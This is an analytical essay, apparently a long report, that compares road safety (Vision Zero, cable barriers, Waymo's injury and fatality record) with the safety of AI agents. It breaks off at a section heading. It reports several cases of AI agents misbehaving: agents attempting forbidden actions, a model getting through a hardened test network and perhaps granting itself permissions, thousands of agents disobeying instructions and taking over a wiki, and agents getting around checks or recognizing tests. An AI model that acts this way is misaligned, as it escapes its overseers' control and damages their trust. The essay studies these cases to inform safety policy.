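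American road deaths fell 11% in two years, from 41,025 in 2023 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. They fell another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, although people drove more. The federal government adopted the Safe System approach in 2022, but the decline is weak evidence that the approach worked, because deaths had risen sharply during the pandemic and were probably going to fall anyway, and few American roads could have been redesigned in so short a time. An American is still more than five times as likely as a Swede to die on the road. Americans drive more, but that explains only part of the gap.

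In 2018 the World Resources Institute, a research organization, and the World Bank compared 53 countries. The ones that had taken a Safe System approach had both the lowest death rates and the largest reductions over about 20 years. This doesn't prove that the approach works, though politicians and campaigners often cite it as proof. The Safe System countries were mostly rich and well governed, with new cars, good hospitals and police who enforced the rules. Governments that cared enough about road deaths to adopt a new strategy probably did other useful things as well. There were also only a few such countries, and the researchers decided which ones qualified when they already knew that Sweden and the Netherlands had done well.

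Britain had no national Vision Zero goal during most of this period, yet its road deaths fell by roughly 55%, from about 3,600 in 1997 to about 1,600 in 2024. Its death rate is close to Denmark's. British engineers still built roundabouts, barriers and speed cameras, so the decline is consistent with the case for redesign. It suggests that a country's official philosophy matters much less than what its engineers build.

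### Cities that adopted the name

Dozens of American cities adopted Vision Zero after 2014, and a 2025 Washington Post investigation examined cities where deaths had risen since.

Los Angeles is one of the clearest failures. In 2015 its mayor promised to end traffic deaths by 2025. The city had 186 deaths in 2015 and just over 300 in 2024, an increase of more than 60%, while deaths nationwide rose by about 11%. In 2015 the city also approved a long-term plan for safer streets, including hundreds of miles of protected bicycle lanes. Campaigners said that by 2024 it had built only about 5% of what it had planned. In March 2024, frustrated voters passed a law requiring the city to make the planned changes to a street whenever it repaved it.

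New York did more. It lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014, rebuilt many junctions and installed a large network of speed cameras. Deaths fell from almost 300 in 2013 to just over 200 in 2018, rose above 270 in 2021, and were about 250 in 2024. In the first half of 2025 they were back at a record low. From 2013 to 2024, New York's deaths fell by about a sixth while the national total rose by about a fifth, so the city did well compared with the rest of the country, even though it fell short of the promised zero.

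A comparison of two cities can't prove that construction made the difference. Los Angeles has wider and faster roads than New York, and homelessness there leaves more people on foot beside heavy traffic. Cities may also redesign the streets that are politically easiest to change, which are seldom the most dangerous ones. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because announcing a safety policy doesn't slow cars down or make a wide street with a 40 mph limit less deadly.

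Sweden had the same experience at first. Three years after parliament adopted Vision Zero, the country had 50 more road deaths a year. It had the goal, the principles and a few trial roads. By January 2004 it had 950 km of 2+1 road, and deaths had begun to fall. Other things changed in those years too, so the timing is only suggestive, but it makes sense that deaths fell when the barriers were built rather than when parliament adopted the policy.

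The goal may still have mattered indirectly. The road administration approved its first barrier a year after the vote, despite loud objections, and officials who are trying to eliminate deaths have a good reason to accept more crashes that only damage cars. But nobody can observe what Sweden would have done without Vision Zero. A government can expect with some confidence that putting a barrier down the middle of a busy, undivided country road will roughly halve the deaths and serious injuries there. It has much less reason to expect any particular fall in its national total, and hardly any reason to expect a fall if it adopts the goal and builds nothing.

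## Driverless cars: a better driver or a better road

The Swedish road administration changed the road rather than the driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's driverless-car project, took the opposite approach. Its taxis carry passengers along ordinary American streets with nobody at the wheel, so their record shows how much harm a better driver can prevent without rebuilding roads. Their crash reports also give a rough idea of how often a car has to choose between victims, and their software faults show what can happen when the same code drives thousands of vehicles.

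### Injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
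| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| All injury crashes, including other types | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |

Junction crashes have almost disappeared. Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up nearly half of the remaining crashes, mostly because a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

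Waymo's staff did this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They counted crashes from the reports that driverless-car companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they took police records from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They then raised the human figure, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human one. Some correction is clearly right, but the national estimate may not fit these cities.

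The human crash rate in the comparison covers everyone who drives there, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would have a lower rate, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Two other possible explanations account for little of the gap. One is that Waymo's cars are fairly new, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. The other is that the cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

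The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently analyzed the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates and judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

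The close match with Waymo's 82% is reassuring, since the institute prepared the data in its own way, though it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its mileage, so the good record can't be extended to driverless cars in general. It is also limited to city streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. A fleet that would average three fatal crashes over some distance has a 5% chance of covering that distance with none. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/*n* per mile. To show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average in 2013, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

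Waymo has almost reached that distance, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports the second death, in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to the crash report Waymo filed, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car had slowed to turn into a parking lot and was giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. The collision threw him into the path of another car.

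Each fatal crash greatly increases the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 per 100 million | Highest rate still plausible after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 per 100 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 per 100 million |

Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a rate twice the national average or one much lower than average. At the average rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, which is too close to two to show a difference. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would have needed about another year and a half without a fatal crash to reach the required 578 million miles. In August 2026, however, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to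 hit Waymo* (2026). This third fatal crash raises the requirement to 711 million miles.

Other drivers seem to have caused these deaths, so leaving them out is a reasonable way to judge Waymo's software, and it might bring the count down to zero. But the human figure would then have to leave out the same kind of death, so it would be lower than 1.09, and proving that Waymo was below it would take more miles. The national average is an imperfect comparison anyway, because it includes freeways and country roads. It is also rather strict on Waymo, because it counts each death once even if five cars were in the crash, while Waymo counts every fatal crash its cars are in.

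A fleet much safer than average could also fail the zero-death test. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were a fifth of the average, it would still have about a 45% chance of at least one in 275 million miles.

Serious injuries offer better evidence. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Two of the three were probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, so it would be rash to assume that deaths have fallen as much. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own model of how everyone would have behaved.

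Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271 million miles, and a new version can be worse than the last. All these calculations treat the versions as one driver with a constant level of skill.

### School buses and construction sites

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after one of Waymo's cars failed to do so in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. Waymo later recalled the software. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company traced the fault to a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. At some stopped buses, the software calculated that the car was blocking a vehicle with priority, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

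This was an ordinary error. School buses stop on every school day, and any learner driver knows the rule about them. The situation resembles a conflict between two duties, but it wasn't a forced choice, because waiting would have hurt nobody.

Construction sites have caused more trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and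 barred the cars from every freeway in California. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones and no vehicles had collided. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. This was the second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A single car may meet a closed freeway lane only occasionally, and the cones will be laid out differently each time, so the first of these incidents were long-tail cases. By November such incidents no longer were, since the department had recorded similar ones on 18 May and Waymo had recalled the fleet in June for much the same problem. A situation that one driver meets once a year will occur about ten times a day in a fleet of 4,000 cars, so a fleet operator should treat many supposedly rare situations as routine.

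| What the cars did | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| Passed stopped school buses (2025) | Ordinary error |
| Entered construction closures (2026) | Long-tail case at first, ordinary error by November |
| Tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (November 2026) | Long-tail case |
| Stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error (October 2025) | Ordinary error |
| Stayed on a teenager's foot for over eight minutes (November 2025) | Long-tail case |
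| Blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting (March 2026) | Long-tail case |

None of the six is a dilemma, since each car had a harmless or much less harmful option. Most also barely affect Waymo's injury statistics. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that blocked ambulances and junctions rarely appear in the data that companies must report. A patient who dies because an ambulance arrives late would not count as a crash victim.

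The freeway crash is a more striking omission from Waymo's comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. The fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison covers only city streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it excludes this one on both counts.

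### Do trolley cases arise?

Developers have long said that driverless cars don't face such dilemmas. Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, said in 2016 that the company's cars had never had to choose between hitting a pram and hitting a grandmother. At that time the cars had driven a tiny fraction of today's distance, nearly always with a person ready to take over.

Waymo's crash reports now allow a better test. Understanding AI examined all 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag.

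| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| A vehicle or bicycle hit a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

None of the 78 descriptions involves a choice between victims, though the true share could still be as high as about 4%. If that limit applied to all of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record, there would be at most about seven forced choices in 271 million miles. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo wrote the reports and may not have mentioned an alternative that its car rejected. The estimate also leaves out dilemmas in which nobody was hurt. Even so, it supports Lundgren's suspicion that such cases are a small part of the problem.

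The nearest thing to a dilemma is a crash in Phoenix. A dog ran into the road, the Waymo braked and moved into the right lane, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Somebody at Waymo had to decide, directly or through training, how much risk to the people behind is acceptable to avoid hitting a dog. The German commission's rule that people come before animals helps a little, but it doesn't specify how hard a car may brake. Chatham is therefore right about choices between certain victims, but he would be wrong to conclude that the cars never trade one party's risk against another's, because they do so whenever they brake in traffic.

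Deciding what a driverless car should do after a crash has been harder than deciding whom it should hit. In 2023 another vehicle struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Two years later, a teenager opened the door of the Waymo in the table above and got out while it was moving. The car stayed on his foot when it should have rolled off. "Always pull over" and "never move" are both bad rules. The cars needed better information about who was under them, and perhaps a person to call.

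### A driver with a system around it

Waymo's injury record is strong evidence against the view that large safety gains require new surroundings, since nobody rebuilt Phoenix for its cars. An 82% reduction is twice what roundabouts achieve for injury crashes, and it applies on every street a car uses. People working to make AI models themselves more reliable can reasonably be encouraged by this.

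Waymo put a better driver on the road, but it also controls where and how its cars operate. It decides which streets they may use, maps them in advance and avoids cities with much snow. The cars keep to the speed limit, and passengers must wear seat belts. When the software can't interpret a situation, it can request advice from staff. The company tests each release before sending it out and can correct the whole fleet through a recall. California's regulator could ban the cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets, much as a firm might withdraw one of an AI agent's permissions and keep the rest. System safety engineers recommend these kinds of control. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely.

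Nobody has measured how much of the 82% comes from the software and how much from these arrangements. To find out, Waymo would have to run the same software on public roads without the limits or help, and no regulator should allow that. In the freeway crash, a routing error took the car somewhere it wasn't meant to be, which shows on a small scale what can happen when a limit fails.

Limiting where a driverless car can go also creates dangers at the edge of its permitted area. According to Understanding AI, a passenger in Miami reported in March 2026 that construction had forced their Waymo to that boundary, where it braked hard and blocked a freeway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved round it. A stopped car may be a hazard, so Waymo's engineers have to plan where a car can stop as well as where it can drive.

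Having one driver for a whole fleet matters most to people who worry about catastrophes, because all the cars can fail at once. In April 2026 the cars of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make them at the same time. An average over 271 million uneventful miles is very little help in estimating the chance of a failure like this, or a worse one. The same central control lets a company correct every car within days once it understands a fault, though the first correction may not work, as the construction sites show.

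### What a safer road would add

Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, or roughly 200 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. Even if its cars prevent 82% of injury crashes on those miles, they barely change the national total. To cut that total by 10%, driverless cars with the same record would have to do about 12% of all driving. A roundabout improves only one junction, but it protects everyone who passes through from the day it opens, whatever they are driving.

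Better drivers will eventually make some road projects less valuable. Suppose a junction has ten injury crashes a year, and a roundabout would prevent 40% of them, as the average of 44 studies suggests. With today's drivers, the roundabout would prevent four crashes a year. If every car had Waymo's record, there would be only 1.8 crashes a year without the roundabout, and it would prevent 0.7 of them. A council choosing now still has good reason to build it, because ordinary cars will stay on the road for decades and most of the benefit will come in those years.

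Safer roads would also protect people from driverless cars' mistakes. On the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, a shoulder would have given the stopped Waymo somewhere to go, and a stronger railing might have kept the truck from falling. At a construction site, cones only mark the area as closed, but a heavy barrier keeps out both drunk drivers and robotaxis that make a mistake. Crews can't put up heavy barriers for every short job, and a barrier can injure the people in a car that hits it. Waymo would still have to fix its software, but road workers' lives would depend less on whether it did.

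A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how the car and the road can work together. A Waymo hit and hurt a child near a primary school during the morning drop-off. The company says its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a person could have. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away.

Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached the child, which reduced its squared speed by 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph would have required a reduction of only 15² = 225, so if the car had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the distance to spare. The city could have lowered the car's speed to 15 mph by moving a sign. A lower limit also helps more when drivers obey it, as Waymo's cars are designed to do.

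## Which conditions behind the road results hold for AI

A council that lowers car speeds by moving a sign can be fairly sure that fewer people will get hurt, because several conditions already hold. Engineers know that speed causes the injuries. The police and hospitals count the injured. The council owns the street, most drivers don't cancel out the benefit by becoming careless, and the street will still be much the same when the results come in. Firms that use AI agents can meet some of these conditions, occasionally better than a road authority can.

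### Looking for an equivalent of speed

AI has no equivalent of crash speed, which road designers can measure and keep below what the body can bear. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2023 workshop on why people can't agree what a safe AI system is. A safe system might be one that harms nobody, one that does more good than harm, or one that does less harm than whatever it replaces. They suggest ranking harms by how badly a system hurts each person and how many people it reaches. A social media feed that slightly worsens the body image of millions could then rank as high as a system that does rarer, more violent harm. But nobody has a common measure for harms as different as a teenager's unhappiness and a wrongful dismissal, which this ranking would need.

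Permissions look more promising, since a firm can list them before anything goes wrong. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents attempted a forbidden action and how often the action took effect. In one of the harder conditions, Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%. The checks around the model therefore stopped half of the attempted violations without making it behave any better.

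Unlike energy, the risks from separate permissions can't be added together. An agent is fairly harmless if it can read the payroll but not send anything, or send email but not read the payroll. With both permissions, it can leak every salary in the firm. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider.

For lost files, a firm can set something close to a speed limit, based on how fast the agent deletes files and how many can be restored. Suppose an agent deletes ten files a second by mistake, and someone notices after five minutes. It has deleted 3,000 files. If a backup restores 98% of them, the firm loses 60. To lose no more than five, the firm should limit the agent to 50 deletions a minute. Tingvall and Haworth derived road speed limits from what the body can survive in much the same way. The firm can check its figures by deleting a test folder and timing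 the recovery.

The calculation doesn't work when one action does all the damage. Slowing an agent down doesn't help if the first email it sends contains a secret. Limiting the number of users does help, because a flaw in an agent with 100 users can leak only 100 people's secrets, but a developer who wants a million customers can't keep that limit for long. None of these measures is much use against bad medical advice.

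They also assume that the limits hold. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network in every run, and a model that can do that may be able to give itself permissions nobody granted.

### What companies have to report

Road deaths nearly always enter an official record, so Swedish researchers could compare deaths before and after a barrier went up. Laws that could produce similar records for AI are very new. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, which lawmakers think pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. It has another for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models. The deadlines below come mainly from the amended EU text in the European Commission's *Article 73* and the Californian text that CounselStack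 reproduces.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Unclear, because the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
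| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |

Article 73's duty to report may already be in force, but for a category of systems that mostly has no legal effect until next year. In July 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, and some to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

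*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea as of November 2025. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, so its totals can't be used to compare accidents. California's SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

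An incident in May 2026 showed how much these laws can miss. Thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 messages on the site, a wiki for programmers. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with chatter is hardly serious damage to property. OpenAI had also signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, as Constantin (2026)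 points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. People who worry about losing control of AI would want to know that thousands of agents had disobeyed at once, even if nobody was hurt.

Swedish ministers can find out how many people died on the roads without asking carmakers, but even the regulator has no total for AI incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

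The public knows even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only a yearly summary, without company names, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal at Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. A report must include only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. Like the public incident databases, these reports leave out the number of tasks, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

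### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so near misses would give researchers many more cases to learn from. Hennis notes that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but the EU code mentions them three times, for instance as a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework.

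A firm can collect its own near misses by logging every action that its permission checks block. Suppose its agents cause two permanent losses a month. If a new safeguard reduces that to one, the improvement could easily be luck. But if the checks also block 200 attempts a month, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 30, so a fall to 100 would be convincing evidence of a real change. The firm would still have to find out why the number fell, because an agent that has found a way around the checks also triggers fewer of them.

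Getting competing companies to share such logs is much harder. American aviation is the usual model. Its reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA runs it and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railroads copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that participation could also be low in AI, since developers compete fiercely and are already reluctant to share technical details.

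Compulsory reporting avoids that problem, but companies look for gaps in the definitions. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The wiki incident suggests that AI laws need similar loopholes closed, although the company did report that incident.

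### Who can rebuild an AI system?

The Swedish road administration could install a cable barrier on the E4 without asking drivers. Responsibility for an AI agent is spread across more parties. If an agent emails a firm's salary list to a stranger, the model's developer, the firm, the employee who connected the agent to the payroll and the maker of the mail program could each have prevented it, and each can reasonably blame the other three.

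The firm has more authority over its own systems, though, than most road agencies have over their roads. It can remove a permission in an afternoon, without buying land or closing a motorway. It is harder for other firms to learn from the mistake. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, but it may know nothing about how its customer set up the backups. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres each hold part of the information. The United States collects reports from all of them, which is complicated but probably the right model for agents too.

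Once people have copied a downloadable model, its publisher can't change their copies. The publisher can release a better version but can't make anyone install it, and users can remove any safety training the first version had. A carmaker that recalls a car at least knows roughly who bought it. For downloadable models, the people who run them and the people who might be harmed have the authority to make changes. A bank, for example, can start phoning customers before large transfers.

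*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that the state should write baseline standards, require independent testing, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. These are not yet law, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the state's newer law on auditing creates only a voluntary scheme, so SB 53 is the main law that binds developers.

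A road authority can usually close one dangerous junction and leave the rest of the network open. A shutdown order could work on an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would not stop copies on other people's computers, and it might cut off hospitals and water companies that depend on the model.

There are now some ways to make the owners of harmful systems act, which Einarsson and colleagues had described as "largely nonexistent". Since August 2026 the European Commission has had new powers over AI providers, and it can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. California's Attorney General enforces civil penalties under SB 53, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley.

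### Do safeguards make people careless?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to compulsory safety equipment by driving more aggressively. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, so a driver in a hurry has less reason to slow down. Peltzman concluded that this risk compensation had cancelled nearly all the benefit of American car safety standards, partly by shifting deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. In 1982 Gerald Wilde proposed a more general theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it.

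Later evidence supports a weaker claim. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes Hedlund's 2000 review, which found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. Whether it occurred depended on how visible the protection was, how much effect people thought it had, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. Sports helmets meet all four conditions, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) mentions a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

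People have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel a protection completely. If a device halves the chance of dying in a crash, drivers would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit. The 77% fall in deaths on Sweden's 2+1 roads already includes the effect of any carelessness that the barrier encouraged. Drivers on the rebuilt 90 km/h roads went about 2 km/h faster, but that adds only about 4% to a car's kinetic energy.

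Hedlund's conditions apply fairly well to someone supervising an AI agent. The undo button is visible, people believe it works, checking is tedious, and they can decide how carefully to check. There seems to be no study of whether people check an agent's work less when they know a safeguard is there. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving two groups of office workers the same agent with the same planted mistakes, telling only one group about the safeguard, and counting how many mistakes each group catches.

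Until someone does this, a rough calculation can show how much it might matter. In the earlier example, a company's agents caused five permanent losses in 10,000 tasks, and making 90% of destructive actions reversible cut that to 0.5. Suppose the staff then relax and let three times as many mistakes through. Permanent losses rise to 1.5, still well below five. But backups can't undo the leak of a secret, and if the staff were catching leaks too, three times as many will now get through. The company's clients would then be like Peltzman's pedestrians, bearing more risk because of a protection that covers someone else. A firm that makes some actions reversible should therefore keep checking the rest.

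Risk can also move without anyone choosing to be less careful. *Alignment Backfire* applies the idea to model training, and suggests that training may shift risk from harmful answers, which testers measure, to how models behave in groups or in other languages, which testers rarely measure. This isn't risk compensation in Peltzman's sense, which depends on people taking less care, but it is still a good reason to test more than the behaviour that a safeguard was meant to fix.

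Attackers deliberately change their behaviour to get around safeguards. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of how people use AI to write and judge scientific papers, describes how tools for detecting misuse push skilled cheats to evade them, while honest users put up with false accusations and extra work. Roads have very little of this, because drivers rarely try to defeat safety barriers.

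### Is there time to find out what works?

Sweden opened its first cable barrier in 1998 and published the last evaluation of the programme in 2009. AI models change too quickly to be studied over that long a period. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from always failing on AISI's hardest network to always succeeding, so an evaluation of the older model was soon a poor guide to the newer ones.

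Laws are slow in comparison. Moses points out that a Californian bill normally takes effect the following January, and anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, an emergency power or another special route. The EU has just postponed its main high-risk rules by 16 months. Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but one that waits leaves people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence in the meantime. That is sensible if the evidence arrives before the harm, which is more likely when the harm is wrongly deleted files than when it is a catastrophe.

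Safeguards outside the model go out of date much more slowly. A backup restores a file whichever model deleted it, just as a cable barrier stops a car of any make. A company can also test such safeguards faster than a road authority can test barriers. Suppose its agents do a million tasks a week and cause five losses in every 10,000 tasks. The company could switch on a new safeguard for a random half of the tasks. If the safeguard prevents half of the losses, the company would expect 250 losses without it and 125 with it, a clear difference after only a week. Swedish engineers had to correct for selection and background trends because they couldn't assign barriers at random.

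This advantage disappears for failures that have never happened, because neither group would have any. It would shrink further if AI systems began designing their own successors without human input (recursive self-improvement). California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which would give evaluators more time with each model before the next, though only where the law applied.

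### Lessons from driverless cars

Lee (2024), in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, uses driverless cars to draw lessons for AI as a whole and argues that a productive safety debate needs to get specific. He begins with a 2016 newspaper article about a survey that asked whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. Comparisons between AI and roads also need to be specific. Whether AI is like a road is too broad a question to answer, but a firm can check particular conditions, such as whether it could restore its client records within an hour.

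An automation expert who had worked at the American highway safety agency wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum. The expert had asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles a few weeks before Joshua Brown died in his Tesla in 2016. By the time of the article, people had linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, and the expert was appalled at how little industry and government understood the technology. An owner therefore needs to understand the problem and be willing to act, as well as have the authority to rebuild.

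Others resist the comparison because they think a driverless car has a fairly clear job and fails mostly by not recognizing things, such as a pedestrian in the snow. People who work on alignment worry more about systems that pursue the wrong goal. The car's job is less clear than this suggests, because a good driver also has to predict which people and vehicles are about to move into the lane, and nobody can write that down as a few simple rules. But the critics are right about an important difference. Some AI agents have looked for ways around their limits, which a car that misreads the snow does not do. The road comparison is therefore a better guide to an agent that confuses two people called Anna than to one that breaks out of a test environment.

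| Condition | Roads | AI agents in ordinary use | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable cause of harm | Yes: crash energy, with a limit set by the body | For lost files, but not for leaked secrets or bad advice | No, if the model can get past its limits |
| Counted outcomes | Yes: police and hospital records | Inside a firm that keeps logs; public counts are poor | No catastrophes to count, and few public near misses |
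| An owner who can rebuild | Yes: the road authority | Mostly the firm using the agent | The developer, but nobody once people have copied the model |
| Stable behaviour | Mostly, with some risk compensation | Unknown for staff, no for attackers | No: the model may search for gaps or recognize a test |
| Time to learn | Yes: decades | Yes for safeguards outside the model | Doubtful, with only months between models |

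## Where AI safety effort goes now and what more effort would buy

Lundgren argued that questions about safety requirements should come before crash dilemmas because answering them could save more lives. But if few people work on dilemmas, moving them all to other work would not achieve much. Nobody seems to have directly counted how much research is on dilemmas, though several literature surveys give a rough idea.

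### What researchers write about

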